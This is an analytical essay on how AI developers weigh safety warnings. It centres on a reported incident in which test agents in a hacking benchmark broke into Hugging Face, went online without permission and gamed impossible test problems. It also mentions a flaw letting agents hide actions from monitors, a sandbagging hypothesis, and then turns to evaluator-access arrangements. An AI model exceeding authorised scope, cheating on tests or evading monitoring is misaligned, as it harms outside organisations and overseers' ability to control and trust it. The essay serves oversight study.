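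It is less clear that any of OpenAI's commitments caused the mistake. The company regards these tests as safety work, since it uses the results to decide what protection a model needs before release. People who think of a test as a precaution may be slow to see that it can be dangerous. Stopping a test could also delay a release, so a company has a commercial reason to let the test continue.

A more mundane explanation is that nobody was sure who had the authority to stop a run. Since the incident, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules about who can halt a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests the old rules were unclear. An investigator could compare these explanations by checking how on-call staff handled similar alerts on runs that no release depended on. If staff readily stopped those runs, the wish to finish the important tests would explain the incident better than unclear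 authority.

OpenAI also claims that its present monitors would have caught the activity and alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them during the investigation, when it already knew which kinds of behaviour they needed to spot. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. In June, the on-call staff had two weeks' notice and let the run continue.

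### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

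After the restart on 7 July, OpenAI researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. This supports the view that staff thought they had fixed the problem, because they would surely have started with fewer agents if they had suspected that the models themselves were the cause.

Wijk and colleagues also learned that the agents' instructions had told them to solve each problem only in the intended way. Forlini had noted that OpenAI left the instructions out of its own report.

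The test itself encouraged cheating, and its high rate of impossible problems was also a warning, about the test rather than the models. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems (22%), yet these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another.

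The outside investigators could say almost nothing about why staff did not act, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. The investigators spent six days at the company answering seven agreed questions about the agents. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later, after staff had seen all three early warnings. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

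The investigators also could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants a full investigation to include running every model involved and interviewing staff, a standard this one did not meet. There were so many records that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

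The account of the May and June warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI had little choice but to admit the break-in, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. It had more choice about disclosing the warnings, although they might have come out anyway because 15 American states had told it to keep its documents. European law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and the main model in the attack was never on the market.

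A company can also gain from describing its own accident dramatically. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought OpenAI's first announcement was mainly publicity and only secondarily an apology. The later accounts are harder to read as publicity, because a story about staff who let a run continue does not advertise anything.

### Similar break-ins at Anthropic and Meta

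In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar accidents in which their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

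These companies have quite different doctrines. Anthropic's founders feared an AI catastrophe, while Meta spent years publishing the weights of its models. If each of the three had an independent 10% chance of such an accident in a year, all three would have one in the same year only about once in a thousand years. So either the chance was much higher for everyone, or the accidents had a common cause. Eden's kind of explanation fits neither case well.

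A shared assumption is a better explanation. All three companies tested hacking ability assuming that the test environment would keep any effects away from real systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that no laboratory can guarantee this with current systems. A shared contractor could produce the same pattern without any shared belief, because one supplier's mistake would appear in several companies' tests. An investigator would have to find out who built and checked each environment to distinguish between the two explanations.

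The accidents also differed, since Anthropic blamed a wrong configuration, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown faults. The comparison covers only the break-ins, not whether staff at Anthropic or Meta had seen warnings and carried on, so the June decision may still reflect something particular to OpenAI.

The problem may have appeared less suddenly than the cluster of announcements suggests. OpenAI's disclosure gave other companies a reason to search their records, and companies that search will find more incidents. OpenAI's own review has led it to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If Anthropic had discovered and published its accidents in the spring, OpenAI's on-call staff might have interpreted their alert differently.

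### When OpenAI stopped

Developers do sometimes stop work, as OpenAI did after the attack. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model in the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI wrote that this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

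These pauses followed a public disaster, so they show that OpenAI would stop after serious harm, but not that it would stop for a warning. An incident in September is a better test. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access.

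In late May OpenAI's staff had also seen agents reach the internet without permission, and OpenAI describes no response. The company had the same mission and much the same investors and rivals in September as in May, so those commitments cannot explain why it responded differently. Any of several changes could explain it. By September OpenAI had a new threat model, more monitoring and clearer rules about stopping. It was also under investigation, and a second break-in would have been far more embarrassing than a delay.

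Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on these results before any reported harm to outsiders, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that it always interprets warnings to suit its commercial interest. But this was one decision, taken ten weeks after the worst accident in the company's history. Its response to a similar result after two years without an accident would be more informative.

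Outsiders hear about shelved releases more often than about warnings that staff dismissed, because a company has to explain why a product is missing. If a company shelved releases over two warnings and ignored 20 others that turned out to be harmless, the public record might contain only the two it acted on.

In October METR and Redwood reported that their earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

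## Trials of methods meant to reduce the bias

A developer can try to improve how its staff weigh evidence, or it can change what the organisation does with their conclusions. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew what the agents in the hacking test were doing and let the run continue. If that was a mistake, it was a mistake of judgement. The leaders who restarted the tests in July apparently didn't know something their colleagues already knew, and training in probability would not have given them that information.

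### Correcting a twelve-month plan

*Reference class forecasting* means predicting a project's result from the results of similar past projects instead of from the project's own plan. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested the idea in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a procedure for governments.

Suppose a developer plans to build a monitoring system in 12 months and has records of ten earlier projects of about the same size. For each one, a planner divides the time it took by the time its managers had promised. The ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0. The median is 1.4, so the planner changes the forecast to about 17 months. If the company needs an 80% chance of being ready, she uses 1.8, because eight of the ten projects had that ratio or lower, and gets nearly 22 months. Only two of the ten finished on time, so the original plan has perhaps a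 20% chance. She doesn't need to know why the others were late, which makes it harder for her colleagues to argue that this project will be different.

In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began telling planners how much to add to their cost estimates, using Flyvbjerg's data on overruns. Promoters of a railway had to add 40% for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The method was applied early on to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, which its promoters had priced at £255 million, or £320 million with their own allowance for surprises. The new percentages raised the £255 million estimate to £357 million for a 50% chance and £400 million for an 80% chance. In 2014 the city opened a single line, made from parts of two planned routes, for £776 million. Even the corrected forecast looks far too low, although the comparison is rough because the route and the price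 level had changed.

Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on records of real projects in 2016 and found that it predicted cost and time better than the usual alternatives. But nobody's funding depended on the forecasts in their test. A promoter who knows that officials will add 40% can submit £86 million instead of an honest £120 million, and the total will still come to about £120 million. No government appears to have assigned the method to projects at random, so any fall in overruns after officials introduced it could be due to other reforms or larger budgets.

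The choice of past projects for comparison matters more when a technology is new. A company that expects to build an AI system able to do research on its own could compare the plan with its last five model launches, which were a few months late, or with promises of commercial fusion power, which have not yet been met. A manager committed to the plan will prefer the first comparison and a sceptic the second. The company could ask an outsider to choose which past projects to use before anyone looks at their results, but the outsider would still be guessing which comparison is appropriate.

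Records can also leave out projects that never finished. If the developer in the example had abandoned five other projects, only eight of 15 would have been ready within 22 months, or 53% instead of 80%. The method is also of little use for threat models, because a kind of harm that has never happened has no past cases to count.

### An hour of training

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues entered thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to less than an hour of training, which taught them to look for comparable past events, average several estimates and keep track of their errors. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the training had reduced Brier scores, which measure forecast error, by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

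Working in teams helped more. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in the first year teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone.

The tournament provides unusually good evidence because the researchers assigned people at random and scored hundreds of questions. But the volunteers had no employer with a stake in the answers, and the researchers put the teams together. Members of a team inside an AI company chose to work there and may report to someone who has a view on the question. Training might also make a company's forecasters less overconfident, and so improve their Brier scores, without making their forecasts any less favourable to the company's plans. Even the tournament's best forecasters later underestimated progress in AI.

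### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the *analysis of competing hypotheses* to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each hypothesis. Suppose a developer's new model has done badly on a hacking test:

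| Evidence | The model is weak | It held back on purpose | The test is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scored low on the test | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It found similar flaws during ordinary coding work | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Another model scored as expected on the test | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The matrix is useful mainly because it shows that the low score, which everyone in the office is talking about, fits all three hypotheses and so cannot help the analyst choose between them. Heuer then tells the analyst to prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which here is that the model held back.

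That conclusion may well be wrong. Suppose that, before seeing the last two items, the analyst thought there was a 78% chance that the model was weak, a 2% chance that it had held back, and a 20% chance that the test was faulty. Suppose also that a weak model has a 10% chance of succeeding in ordinary coding work, compared with 80% under the other two hypotheses, and that another model has a 10% chance of scoring normally if the test is faulty and a 90% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the model still has a 70% chance of being weak and only a 14% chance of having held back. The matrix leaves out how likely each hypothesis was to begin with, and a simple count of inconsistencies also leaves out how strong they are.

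Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not on a problem with a known correct answer. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their tendency to favour an initial hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2020) also tested the method and found that it did not significantly reduce this tendency. In a related paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami got better results by averaging several analysts' probabilities and correcting them so that they added up properly.

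A completed matrix might still be useful to a manager, who can see which evidence an analyst considered and challenge a specific entry. The trials mainly tested whether filling in the matrix improves the analyst's own conclusion, and there is little evidence that it does, despite decades of official use of Heuer's method.

### The CIA's rival team

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let outside experts examine US intelligence agencies' secret files on the Soviet Union and write competing estimates. The panel on Soviet aims, chaired by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, became known as Team B. According to the panel's report, the organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

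Team B made some fair criticisms. The agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force for much of the 1960s, and their analysts tended to assume that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But Team B's own forecasts were too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the real number was around 235. It also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. Failure to find a system can be weak evidence against its existence, but it cannot be evidence for it, since finding the system would then have to make its existence less likely.

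The exercise corrected for one commitment by adding another, and no third panel argued that the agencies were exaggerating. An AI developer that invites only critics who fear a catastrophe will learn where it has been complacent, but probably not where it has overstated a danger. It would do better to invite critics from both sides, have someone else choose them, and ask each for forecasts that it can score later.

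### Why Google's managers didn't use the odds

Google closed its first prediction market in 2011, although its employees had produced fairly accurate odds. Schwarz explains in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that the team had built the market as a product for the public. American gambling law was an obstacle, and after the financial crisis the government was no longer willing to loosen the rules, so the engineers moved on. Bo Cowgill, one of the founders, later regretted that they had not valued the internal market for its own sake.

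Schwarz started a second market at Google in April 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed bets by late 2022. He offered it to the teams that forecast how many computers and how much land and power Google's data centres would need, where an error could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that it would make their forecasts more accurate, but their bosses rewarded them for forecasts that other teams could follow and adjust. The forecasting process also helped settle which parts of Google got scarce computing power, and a market price would have disrupted those agreements.

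He had met a blunter refusal at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. A vice-president there told him that forecasts of safety measures would help information pass between divisions, but that his own division's goal was to restrict it.

Schwarz also chose the wrong questions for the market. In 2022 it ran a contest on language models, and six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which alarmed Google's executives. Schwarz says that most employees close to the technology were much less surprised, but he had asked them about Google's models, and executives would have wanted to know about Microsoft's and OpenAI's.

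He blames much of this on his own salesmanship, an explanation that also avoids faulting the idea he had spent years promoting. The odds did change at least one decision. A senior executive saw that the first market gave a very low chance of filling a post that Google had been trying to fill for six quarters, and the company then made the hire on time. The second market was still running in August 2024.

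### Arguing against a safety case

Engineers use a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people from outside the company search each case for *defeaters*, doubts that would undermine part of the argument. Because their only job is to find flaws, these reviewers should be less likely than the developer's staff to overlook them.

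In one worked example, a fragment of a cyber safety case has seven parts, all of which have to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment, a developer needs 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the developer is only 95% sure of each part, confidence in the fragment falls to about 70%. A complete case has many more parts, which would lower confidence further, though separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise it.

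Barrett and colleagues worked through an example but did not test whether such a search prevents accidents. The value of a safety case depends on its challengers' willingness to reject it, and at least one in another industry has failed badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had not done its job properly.

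### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access because evaluators used to see a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face break-in began much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain work from such arrangements.

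The dates support its argument all the same.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company computers and desks. Anthropic compared this to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike those inspectors, whom a government sends, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties.

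On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms and draws the same conclusion about the whole programme. The table compares several of the arrangements.

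| Evaluator | Who chose it | What it can see | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic, for a few narrow categories; METR can describe the cuts |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Material for narrow reviews | Anthropic, whose permission it needs to publish |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request cuts; no results on internal-only models |
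| Apollo, at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request cuts, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes one researcher's complaint that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, where a warning like the one in May 2026 might appear. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

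Staff also have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two former employees reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

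The developer chose the evaluator in every row of the table, and a trial in India suggests how much that can matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, which normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the trial does not isolate the effect of who chose the auditor. AI companies do not pay METR and Transluce for this sort of work as the factories paid their auditors, but both organisations do need the companies to invite them back.

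The best evidence that access helps comes from a separate review that Anthropic had arranged earlier in the year. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic had written publicly that AI made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate but omitted how close the company thought it was to a doubling, which is one of the conditions in its threshold for automated research.

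In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It measured progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was founded out of worry about dangerous AI, which could bias it towards this finding. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes the finding more credible.

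Outsiders cannot check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued that the details would have shown rivals how to go faster. That reason is serious, though it would also be convenient for Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could check METR's reasoning without publishing the removed details.

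These terms are still better than what evaluators had a few months earlier. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its results on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal practice for security flaws, but it needs a deadline.

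Publication does not oblige a developer to act. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Schwarz's managers at Google also accepted that the odds were accurate but did not use them.

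### Investigating accidents

METR wants developers to log every case in which an agent acts against its users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or check an in-depth investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 such cases across several companies. Investigators would search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

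OpenAI has so far agreed to less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI described METR's new assignment, in a footnote, as less extensive than the evaluators had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

Accident investigation in American aviation is more independent. The National Transportation Safety Board chooses its own investigators, can compel companies to hand over records, and publishes its conclusions even if the airline objects. Manufacturers lend it experts but do not write its findings. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975 because the board often had to judge the department's own regulators. Flying has become far safer since then, but engines, radar and pilot training have also improved, so nobody knows how much the investigations contributed.

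Since 1976 NASA has also run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses, so researchers can study warnings that were not followed by a crash. A similar log at OpenAI would help outsiders judge the decision of 27 June 2026, because it would include the earlier alerts that came to nothing.
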